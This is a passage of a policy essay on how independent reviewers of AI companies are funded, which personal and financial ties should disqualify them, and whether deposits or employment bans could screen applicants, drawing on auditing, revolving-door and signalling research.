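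Concern for reputation keeps an auditor honest only if people eventually learn whether its reports were right. When an auditor gives a distressed company a clean report and the company goes bankrupt a year later, the mistake is obvious, and investors may sue. A lenient reviewer of AI risk, like a lenient IVO, could go for years without a disaster that exposed its mistake. Fees therefore probably pose a greater risk of bias in AI risk reviews than in the audits where DeFond and colleagues found no effect.

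Even a very large penalty can fail to deter a reviewer from favoring a paying client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and the scandal destroyed the firm. The danger probably failed to deter Andersen partly because the partners who served Enron gained most from keeping the client, while the whole firm carried the risk.

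Reformers have often tried to weaken the link between a fee and a favourable result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for a rating upfront. The Illinois AI law forbids payment that depends on what the auditor finds. Both rules apply only to the current fee, but in the opening example the whole $800,000 comes from the next contract.

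### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. This figure covers capacity in general and is not Accenture's fee.

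Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic was unusually frank in saying that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither existed yet. Still, $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, would be enough to start a pool. A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had suggested setting one up at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found.

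The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture sells its clients help deploying Claude, and the two companies launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

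These ties create a conflict of interest that is largely separate from the evaluation fee. If Faculty reported that Claude often deceived its users, some of Accenture's clients might stop buying help with Claude. Accenture would then lose money even if Anthropic took the criticism well and renewed every contract. Paying Faculty from a pooled fund would not remove this conflict.

Accenture has some protection that a small evaluator lacks, because it is a huge firm with many other clients and also sells a rival's products. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) mentions a deal with OpenAI, announced a week earlier, to train hundreds of thousands of Accenture workers on ChatGPT Enterprise. If Anthropic dropped Accenture, the firm could sell more of OpenAI's models. A scandal over a dishonest review might also cost it far more than $8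 million. But Andersen was also a huge firm with many clients, so size offers only limited reassurance.

Anthropic says Accenture understands how businesses use AI, which could help Accenture's evaluators find failures that a research nonprofit would not think to look for. It would make sense to use Accenture to test for those failures and to rely on a reviewer without a sales business for the overall judgment of risk. Anthropic has partly done this by also bringing in METR, which takes no fee.

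### Reviewers who refuse fees

METR has the clearest policy among the reviewers now working inside AI companies. It is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. AVERI is less strict and accepts money from employees who aren't executives.

METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier said METR was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. A company can't easily direct its employees' gifts, but their wealth often depends on its share price. An employee might hesitate to give again to a group whose report had just lowered that price.

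Refusing payment from the companies it reviews makes it harder for a reviewer to hire. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given how fast pay at AI companies was rising. Reviewers need people who can tell a sound analysis of AI research from a weak one, and those are the people AI companies most want. A reviewer that refuses company payment could therefore end up with less skilled staff than one that charges fees.

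Few reviewers rely on a single source of funding. Brundage and colleagues describe the field as funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Readers can therefore learn little about a particular review from an organisation's overall funding policy unless the organisation also discloses who paid for that review.

### Whether free models and credits are pay

METR takes no fees, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of companies' AI models, for evaluations, research and engineering. The theft of one of its access keys in March 2026 gave outsiders a rare idea of what such credits can be worth. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that the thieves used $600,000 worth of credits that METR wasn't paying for, and that nobody noticed for weeks.

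Some free access clearly isn't pay. A reviewer can't test an unreleased model without using it, and charging for that would only make the review more expensive. The equipment and workspace that, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic provides to METR's embedded team aren't pay either, because they're of little use to METR for anything except reviewing Anthropic.

Credits for a reviewer's other research are different, because the reviewer would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. Barnes counts free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and says several companies provide it even when METR isn't evaluating their models. If a reviewer received $600,000 in such credits every year, and a critical report cut the chance of keeping them from 90 to 50 percent, the expected loss would be $240,000. That figure probably overstates the temptation somewhat, since few researchers would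 use as many credits if they had to pay full price. But it is large enough that a reviewer who says "we take no payment" hasn't fully explained who supports them.

Donors could replace these credits with grants. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and its *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in July 2026. A similar grant would let a reviewer pay the normal price for public models and accept free use only of the models it was examining. Until then, the reviewer could publish the market value of the credits it receives from each company, listing credits for the review separately from the rest.

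### Who could punish a critical report

Whatever the source of funding, someone can withdraw the money. The source determines who that person is and what kind of report would annoy them.

| Source of money | Who could punish a critical report | How | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The company under review | Ends the contract or takes other business away | A fixed term of several years |
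| Free credits | The company under review | Withdraws the credits | A grant that pays for computing |
| Voluntary industry pool | The contributing companies | Stop contributing or press the fund to drop the reviewer | An independent board and long commitments |
| Compulsory levy | Whoever runs the fund | Gives the reviewer no more work | Random assignment and published reasons |
| Philanthropy | A major donor | Ends its grants | Many donors with different views |
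| Public money | Ministers or agency heads | Cut the budget or replace the reviewer | A budget set several years ahead |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most specific proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to move on after a set period.

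Paying reviewers from a pooled fund reduces each company's power over them but does not remove it. Suppose five companies contribute equally, and a critical report makes one of them 40 percentage points more likely to leave. If it leaves, the fund cuts every reviewer's budget by a fifth. A critical reviewer with a $2 million budget would then expect to lose $160,000, compared with $800,000 if that company paid it directly. The other reviewers would also lose money and might resent the critical one. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving.

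None of the contributors would want reviewers to conclude that the whole industry should slow down, so they might agree to favour applicants who find that idea extreme. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent administrator, which would make this harder, but they also want industry to advise the fund and help write the standards for assessors. It would be safer to let the companies comment on applicants' computer security, which is a legitimate worry, but keep them out of decisions about who gets the work.

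Philanthropic funding may bias a review in the opposite direction. Many people who give money for AI safety believe AI is very dangerous, and a reviewer may worry more about disappointing them with a reassuring report than about offending a company with an alarming one. METR has still published reassuring conclusions several times. It lists a wide range of supporters, from the Pew Charitable Trusts to individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, so losing one would probably matter less to it than to an organisation with a single dominant donor. Epoch AI, by comparison, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

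Public money is steadier for a reviewer inside government. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year, more than most nonprofits in the field could expect to raise. AI companies can't cut that budget, though a government that wants to attract AI investment could. Some reviewers outside government also take public money. METR, for example, receives funding from the institute and earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office. A reviewer with public funders in several countries would be harder for any one government to punish.

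There isn't enough evidence yet to say which arrangement is best. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but they recommend no model and call for research instead. Governments could run that research fairly cheaply. Connecticut, for example, could randomly assign verifiers to some developers in its pilot, pay them from a common fund, and compare their findings with those of verifiers that other developers hired directly. With at most five verifiers, the results would be rough, and a second team would have to recheck some of the work in both groups to show which findings were more accurate.

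None of these arrangements would stop a company from punishing a reviewer by withholding access. METR's staff have felt that pressure even without taking fees. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving assessors a protected way to report interference and penalising companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could do little to enforce such a penalty, because the company could leave.

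## Which ties should disqualify a reviewer, and who would be left

A nonprofit that refuses every fee can still send in a reviewer who owns shares in the company under review, hopes to work there or is married to an employee. Strict rules against such ties would make reviews easier to trust, but they would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Many of the world's experts on AI companies' models work for those companies, and some of those who leave join groups that review the companies.

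### Shares, jobs, family and friends

Shares are the simplest tie to judge. A reviewer with $2 million of a company's shares would lose $40,000 if her report lowered their value by 2 percent. She could end the conflict by selling, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts interests held through a spouse or dependant. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a similar rule.

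A reviewer who owns shares in a rival has a reason to be too harsh, because a critical report on Anthropic might be good for OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, for leaving a gap on this point in its standard, AEF-1. The standard bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator. It requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from having control.

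Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded reviewers, received an investment in April 2025 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It isn't public whether Anthropic still has the stake or any control over Goodfire. American heart associations sensibly let experts with ties to the maker of a competing drug join discussions of their treatment guidelines, but not vote on the affected recommendations. Goodfire could similarly report what it finds inside OpenAI's models and leave the overall judgment of risk to someone else.

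Job ties are harder to define. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to its GPT-4o safety document, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. He also notes that a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show the researcher's recent job there.

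He contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The comparison supports a longer disclosure period but not a ban, because authors with such interests can still publish. A former employee also has advantages as a reviewer, such as knowing which internal tests exist and which colleagues to ask about them. The main danger is that she will defend decisions she helped make, or attack the people who overruled her. A rule against reviewing her own past work would reduce much of that danger without excluding her entirely.

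Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of a family tie in which a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the connection. Anthropic's criteria would cover this tie if the sister worked at the company, because they include relatives as well as partners and housemates.

Friendship may influence a reviewer more than a small shareholding does, since she can sell the shares but will keep seeing her friends. Friendship is also nearly impossible to regulate, because an organiser can check a share register but can't reliably decide which colleagues from ten years ago count as friends.

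### How financial auditors handle the same ties

Accountants who audit US listed companies have detailed rules on disqualifying ties, mainly from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The strictest cover the audit team, the people who supervise it, and certain others at the firm who could influence the audit. Congress added a rule on auditors who later take jobs at companies they audited in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the Enron scandal.

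| Tie | Rule for US financial auditors | A version for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The team, its supervisors, their spouses and dependants may own none in the client | The same, extended to the company's main rivals |
| Past job at the company | No part in auditing a period when the person worked there | Disclosure for four years; no review of the person's own work |
| Talks about a job | The person reports them and leaves the audit until they end | The same |
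| Later job at the company | The firm can't audit it for a year if a team member takes a top finance post | A second reviewer rechecks the person's work |
| Family | No spouse, parent, sibling or child of the team in an accounting or financial oversight role | No close relative in research leadership, safety or senior management |
| Friends and shared offices | No specific ban | Disclosure; separate offices |

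The SEC also has a general test for ties that its specific rules don't cover. An auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. This test could rule out an auditor with a very close friendship, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the person applying it.

METR disclosed that a team member was in job talks with Anthropic and had a colleague check the work, which was more than the AEF-1 question required. Under the accounting rule on job talks, METR would also have had to take the person off the review while the talks continued.

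### The proposed five-year ban on AI company pay

Greenblatt's proposed five-year ban would restrict a reviewer's later jobs much more than the accountants' rules do. Section 206 lasts one year, covers only a few senior finance jobs at the audited company, and penalises the audit firm. The five-year ban would cover every job at every AI company, and the burden would fall on the individual. The proposal, which Redwood Research published, doesn't settle whom the ban would bind or how far it would extend. It refers only to "relevant individuals" and puts "(directly?)" before the word "compensated".

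The "relevant individuals" should include more than the people who read the documents, because a director who could soften the final report has as much reason to please a future employer as the analyst who drafted it. It would be reasonable to include everyone who works on the review or can change its conclusions, and to leave out staff who do neither, such as the office manager.

The question mark after "directly" leaves open whether to ban indirect pay too, and that matters more. A ban on direct pay would cover a salary, a consulting fee or a grant of shares from an AI company, but a reviewer could still join Accenture and be paid to help its clients use Claude. A ban on indirect pay would prevent that, but it would also affect people who stay in reviewing. Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. On a strict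 reading, everyone on its payroll gets some of their pay indirectly from AI companies. A ban on direct pay, with a short list of forbidden indirect routes such as consulting through another firm, would be much easier to follow.

"Any AI company" also needs a definition, since almost every large firm now uses or sells some AI. Transluce defines AI developers as the makers of publicly available frontier models, plus affiliates governed by substantially the same people. Its examples are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, with the OpenAI Foundation as an affiliate. Nvidia signed the White House Accord but isn't among the examples. The organiser could publish a list on the day a reviewer signs, so she knows which jobs she is giving up. But the list would miss a start-up founded the next year, which could become a leading developer before her five years end.

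The ban would be especially harsh on people who do short reviews. The reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Suppose such a reviewer has a one in four chance of moving to an AI company within five years, and would earn an extra $400,000 a year there for an average of two and a half years before the ban ended. Signing would cost her an expected $250,000 for six days on site. People who never wanted a job at an AI company would still sign, as would people whom no AI company would hire. Greenblatt wants the first group, but an organiser couldn't easily tell it from the second.

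It's also unclear who would enforce the ban. If the reviewer's contract is with the company under review and that company later hires her, it won't sue over a breach it caused. Her own organisation could sue, but might not want to fight a company it needs access to. A government overseer or an independent trust would have to be a party to the contract, and someone would have to check what former reviewers were earning.

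### Whether California law would void the ban

METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all based in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. In the best-known case on it, Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at Arthur Andersen, had signed an agreement not to do similar work for clients he had recently served for 18 months after he left the firm. In 2008 the California Supreme Court held this restriction void and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints.

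California law became stricter in January 2024. It now expressly voids even narrow noncompete clauses in employment, and a companion section applies no matter where the worker signed. A London reviewer who signed a five-year ban and then moved to San Francisco could probably ignore the ban.

The law voids restraints on people's work, with no exception for good motives. That rule applies even though the ban is meant to protect the public from biased reviews, while ordinary noncompete clauses protect an employer from competition. The California court has been more flexible about contracts between businesses, which it judges by whether they are reasonable. It might therefore uphold a promise by METR as an organisation not to take Anthropic's money, but it probably would not uphold a five-year promise by an individual employee.

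Disclosure rules would still be allowed, because they don't stop anyone from working. Recusal rules would be allowed too, since an organisation can decide which employees do which reviews. An organiser could also refuse applicants who had worked for an AI company in the past year, because turning someone down is different from making her promise not to take another job.

Making a reviewer forfeit pay is riskier, because in 1965 the same court refused to let a company stop a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. A rule that took away a reviewer's bonus if she joined Anthropic might fail in court for the same reason. Her organisation could more safely pay her a bonus for each further year she stayed. It could also keep her on full salary for some months after a sensitive review, since an employer can generally forbid current staff to work for the company they are reviewing.

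A state or federal law could impose a waiting period directly, as section 206 does. But AI has few reviewers, and if the law copied section 206 too closely, Anthropic could stop a critical reviewer like METR from reviewing it for a year by hiring one of METR's staff. This is less of a problem in accounting, where the rule covers only a few top posts. For AI reviews, it would be better to let METR continue, have another group recheck the departing person's work, and disclose the hire.

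### Whether job prospects make reviewers lenient

The case for any ban depends on reviewers going easy on companies that might hire them. That is plausible, but a reviewer can also impress an employer by being very good at finding problems.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues tested these explanations using 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts, which 336 SEC lawyers worked on between 1990 and 2007. Many SEC lawyers later join private law firms, including firms that defend companies against the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by the share of investors' losses each case recovered, whether the SEC charged the chief executive, and whether criminal proceedings followed. Lawyers who later joined these defense firms had on average been tougher. But some results suggested the opposite, including signs of leniency among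 lawyers based in Washington.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a study of the US patent office, found that prospective jobs had the opposite effect. Examiners granted over 10 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms where they might have wanted to work, especially in years when those firms were hiring. The additional patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less.

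Neither study randomly assigned job prospects, so other differences between the people or the cases may explain part of the results. But the contrast makes sense. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who can build a strong case, and a lawyer can show that skill without going easy on the firm's clients. A patent examiner, however, repeatedly deals with firms that benefit directly from her generosity.

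AI reviewers are probably closer to the patent examiners, because the best-paid jobs are at the companies they review. Even so, Anthropic might want to hire a harsh reviewer of Google for its own safety team because of the skill the reviewer showed. A five-year ban on working anywhere in the industry would remove this incentive to be rigorous, along with the incentive to go easy on a possible future employer. A one-year legal ban on joining the company under review would target the harmful incentive more precisely and restrict reviewers' careers much less.

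### The dispute over METR's independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure as the first evidence in his September 2026 case against METR. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal independence rules for accountants. He writes that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their bosses had that history with the client's managers.

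Gyges also traces ties through Coefficient Giving. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre that METR split off from, and several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient. METR also received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it.

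Others have raised closer personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Under a rule like the accountants', the relevant date would be when any talks about the seat began. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

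Gyges somewhat overstates how strict accounting rules are. The SEC's specific bans cover spouses, live-in partners and close relatives, but don't mention friends or former partners. A personal tie usually disqualifies an individual, and the firm can often assign other people to the audit. His point about bosses is stronger, because the rules also cover those who supervise the audit. METR is small enough that its leaders can influence every review, so it is hard to keep a leader's conflict of interest from affecting them.

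*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own policy, under which staff should write down every potential conflict in full and ask "would a reasonable person not affiliated with METR have materially less trust". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities funded by their investors paid for the evaluators. Many people would trust those evaluators less, even if they were all honest. By the policy's test, the shared building and the marriages seem to matter whether or not they changed any report.

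METR's published work is the best reply. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report and in November disagreed with the company over its warning threshold. A group that mainly wanted to protect its friends could have kept quiet both times. METR also discloses ties that its critics then use against it. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

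This reply shows that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if the honest conclusion were that Anthropic should stop, since METR agreed both times that the risk was low. Friendship can also keep a reviewer from thinking of some questions, and published criticism can't reveal which ones. METR's criticisms of Anthropic deserve a lot of weight because its ties to the company give it reasons to hold back, but when METR reassures the public, a second group without those ties should check the work.

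METR could strengthen its position at fairly low cost by working from a building without AI company staff and reporting how many members of each review team have close friends or relatives at the company under review. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Accountants have plenty of experience assessing who is too close to a client, though they may not be able to judge METR's research.

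### How many reviewers there are

METR's website lists 27 technical staff, including Greenblatt, who would be subject to the ban he proposes. Gyges puts the whole organisation at about 35 people. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If it placed six in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36, slightly more than its entire staff.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the wider field has a few hundred specialists, including people at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and similar groups. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators from several organisations inside each company. Two teams of six at each of the six companies would require 72 people.

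Suppose the field has 300 specialists and a third of them are experienced enough for this work. Filling the 72 places would take most of those 100 people. If a five-year ban made a third of the 100 refuse, 67 would remain, and the companies could no longer fill every place. If a quarter of those 67 had once worked at an AI company and the rules excluded them too, about 50 would remain. These shares are guesses, but they illustrate how a few rules that each sound reasonable can together leave too few reviewers in a small field.

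Rules that apply to one company at a time exclude far fewer people. A former OpenAI employee who has sold her shares could sit out reviews of OpenAI and still review the other five companies. Almost all of the 100 could still review at least one company. Organisers should therefore apply exclusions for past jobs, relatives and friends only to the company concerned, and keep industry-wide exclusions for people who own shares in an AI company or are currently paid by one.

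Some reviews need fewer people than an embedded team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. By comparison, METR's assessment of research speed took about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's figures. The same staff could do many more light reviews, but reviewers who see only the company's report can't find what the company left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the light review, although it made no redactions.

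### Five kinds of candidate

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Those reviewers would have plenty of expertise but almost no independence. The more realistic candidates each have a weakness. These ratings are rough judgments based on public information.

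| Candidate | Competence | Commitment | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofit, such as METR | High; has reviewed several risk reports | High | Takes no company fees, but has close social ties | Careful procedures; two near-misses in 2026 |
| Consultancy, such as Accenture | Good on business use; less proven on catastrophic risk | Backed by a large planned investment | Weak; Anthropic pays it, and it sells help with Claude | Probably good; used to clients' secrets |
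| Security assessor, such as Booz Allen | Good on computer security; unproven on research speed | Lasts as long as the contract | Probably fewer social ties, but sells its services to industry and government | Used to classified work, though Edward Snowden worked there |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | High | High | Public money, but ministers want AI investment | Probably good |
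| University group | Strong on methods; less experience of unreleased models | Uneven; teaching competes and students leave | Varies; some academics have company grants or second jobs | Often weak; universities run open networks |

METR scores well on competence and commitment partly because its staff belong to the social world that Gyges distrusts. People who spent years thinking about AI risk, often at low pay by industry standards, know the others who did the same. METR's security procedures are more thorough than the near-misses might suggest. METR (2026) describes one-to-one training in which new staff practise fielding questions about confidential matters, and METR separates sensitive projects even from its other staff.

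Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, would bring a different outlook. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. That outlook would be useful in reviewing a company's coding agents, but it wouldn't help much in judging how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, where METR's analysis depended on choosing the right models and benchmarks.

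Government institutes are the most promising source of reviewers that companies don't pay. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network with ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Members don't necessarily have enough staff to review a frontier company, and they have to compete with AI companies for the same people while offering public-sector salaries.

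No candidate is strong on everything, so it makes sense to combine them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. For a review of research speed, METR could interpret the evidence while a security firm checked that the records provided were complete. A university statistician with no friends in the industry could rerun the benchmark analysis to see how far the result depended on METR's choices, which wouldn't require much knowledge of AI safety.

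Recruiting from other fields would also enlarge the pool, but people need steady work before they will change careers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and support new ones with fees from companies that opt in. Such a body could keep a confidential register of each auditor's shares, past jobs and relatives, and assign them to companies where they have no such ties, so a statistician with a brother at Google would review Meta instead.

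## Whether a deposit or signatures identify serious reviewers

Recruiting from other fields would bring in applicants whom no AI company or organiser has worked with. Most might want to do a careful review, but some would mainly want publicity, and a few might want the secrets. Greenblatt's sketch, which Redwood Research published, would sort them partly by asking for a large deposit, a number of signatures or a government appointment. The theory behind this kind of sorting comes from the economics of hiring.

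### Why a cost can carry information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who can't tell before hiring which applicants will be productive. In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y*, in effort as well as money, but the more productive workers only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

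A less productive worker who met the requirement would be left with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 she would get without the education if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in the example. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

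In Spence's model, all workers gain the same pay rise from the signal. Applicants to review an AI company would gain very different amounts, since a rival could profit far more from the company's secrets than a nonprofit could from doing the review. A signal therefore separates the right applicants from the wrong ones only if it is a greater burden on the wrong ones relative to what they gain.

### How large a deposit each applicant would risk

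Suppose a place as a reviewer is worth *v* to a group, and the organiser asks for a deposit *D*. Tying up the money costs the group a fraction *k* of it, in lost interest or the price of a loan. The group also expects to lose the whole deposit with probability *q*. It will apply if

*v* ≥ *D*(*k* + *q*),

so the largest deposit it would risk is *v*/(*k* + *q*). The table works this out for three applicants, with *k* at 5 percent. All the figures are invented.

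| Applicant | Value of a place (*v*) | Chance of losing the deposit (*q*) | Largest deposit it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious group | $50,000 | 2% | About $714,000 |
| Frivolous group | $20,000 | 50% | About $36,000 |
| Rival's spy | $5 million | 10% | About $33 million |

Any deposit between $36,000 and $714,000 would attract the serious group and put off the frivolous one, but no deposit that attracts the serious group would put off the spy. The spy gains a hundred times as much from a place as the serious group does, while each dollar of deposit costs it only about twice as much (15 cents against 7). Even if the organiser caught every spy and kept every deposit, the spy would still risk up to about $4.8 million. The organiser therefore has to catch spies by checking applicants' ties and security.

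A deposit can also fail to deter a frivolous group that values attention highly. A campaign that thought the publicity was worth $1 million would risk a deposit of about $1.8 million, even with a 50 percent chance of losing it. A deposit large enough to deter this campaign would be far more than the serious group would risk.

Spence points out that a higher education requirement hurts the productive workers without changing anything for the others. Similarly, a $500,000 deposit deters the same frivolous applicant as a $40,000 deposit, but raises the serious group's expected cost from $2,800 to $35,000. An organiser should therefore set a minimum near the bottom of the range, with some margin because it has to guess the figures. If places went to the highest bidders instead, two serious groups competing for one place could push each other towards $714,000, and the spy would outbid both.

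The formula also assumes that the group can find the money. A serious group might be willing to risk $714,000 but have only $100,000 in the bank. If it had to borrow the rest at 30 percent, the most it would risk would fall to about $156,000, and a small university lab might find no lender at all. The US Supreme Court objected to expensive election filing fees for a similar reason in 1972. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, it found that the fees fell "with unequal weight" on candidates and voters depending on their ability to pay.

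Spence was writing about people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. That describes a new applicant much better than METR, which reviews several companies and would lose a great deal if readers stopped believing it. An organiser would learn little about METR from a deposit that it couldn't learn from METR's published reviews. Waiving the deposit for groups with a track record would save them money, but it would also give them another advantage over newcomers.

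The employer in Spence's model also eventually learns how productive its workers are and adjusts its beliefs, but an organiser may never learn that a reviewer passed secrets to a rival. The organiser could therefore keep believing for years that large deposits come from trustworthy groups.

### When a group should lose its deposit

Greenblatt doesn't say when a group would lose its deposit, and the calculation depends heavily on this. If the organiser always returned the money, *q* would be zero for every group. The frivolous group would then deposit up to $400,000 and the serious one up to $1 million. An organiser could still separate them with a deposit of, for example, $500,000, but a deposit that large would exclude far more groups that don't have the money.

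A company would probably want the reviewer to lose the deposit after a leak, but it is difficult to prove who leaked. Many of the company's own staff may have read the same report, so a passage that appeared in a newspaper might have come from any of them, unless something in the copy identified its source. Reviewers will rarely lose their deposits if the organiser demands strong proof, but accepting weak proof means honest reviewers will sometimes lose theirs over an employee's leak. A spy might escape under either standard by quietly passing the secrets to their employer, while a careless but honest group would be easier to catch.

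A missed deadline is much easier to establish. It would also identify groups that wanted a place for the press release and never meant to finish the work, which a deposit can deter. But a company can make a reviewer late by answering questions slowly or arguing over redactions, so the organiser would have to exclude any time the reviewer spent waiting for the company.

Making reviewers forfeit the deposit for poor work comes closest to what the public cares about, but this rule would also be the easiest to abuse. Suppose the company decides what counts as poor, and a serious but critical group thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing its money. The largest deposit it would risk falls from $714,000 to about $91,000, while a friendly group would still risk the full $714,000. A $200,000 deposit would then deter the critical group but not the friendly one. A narrower, safer rule would take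 the deposit if the group published nothing or left out a required part, such as its opinion of the redactions, but not because someone disagreed with its reasoning.

An organiser could split a reviewer's deposit in two, as Canada once did with election deposits. Candidates put down $1,000. They got half back only if they won 15 percent of the vote, and the risk of losing the other $500 was meant to make them file their financial reports. An organiser could return half of the reviewer's deposit when a complete review is published, and the rest a year later if nobody had traced a leak to the group. Tying up the money for longer would cost more.

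The company shouldn't decide these cases. An arbitrator or a court could decide any that are disputed. The company shouldn't receive the money either, since it would then profit from accusing its critics. In Britain, lost election deposits go to the Treasury. International IDEA's *Is there a legally mandated filing fee and/or deposit?* quotes a provision of Canadian election law that lets a court increase a different kind of deposit, a $1,000 security for legal costs, if it considers that just. For AI reviewers, a power to reduce the deposit would be more useful.

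### What deposits have done in elections

Nobody has tried deposits for AI reviewers, but many countries have used them for election candidates. Britain introduced them in 1918 because of concern about "frivolous" candidates, according to the House of Commons Library. Candidates paid £150 and lost it if they won less than an eighth of the vote. Since October 1985, the deposit has been £500 and the threshold 5 percent.

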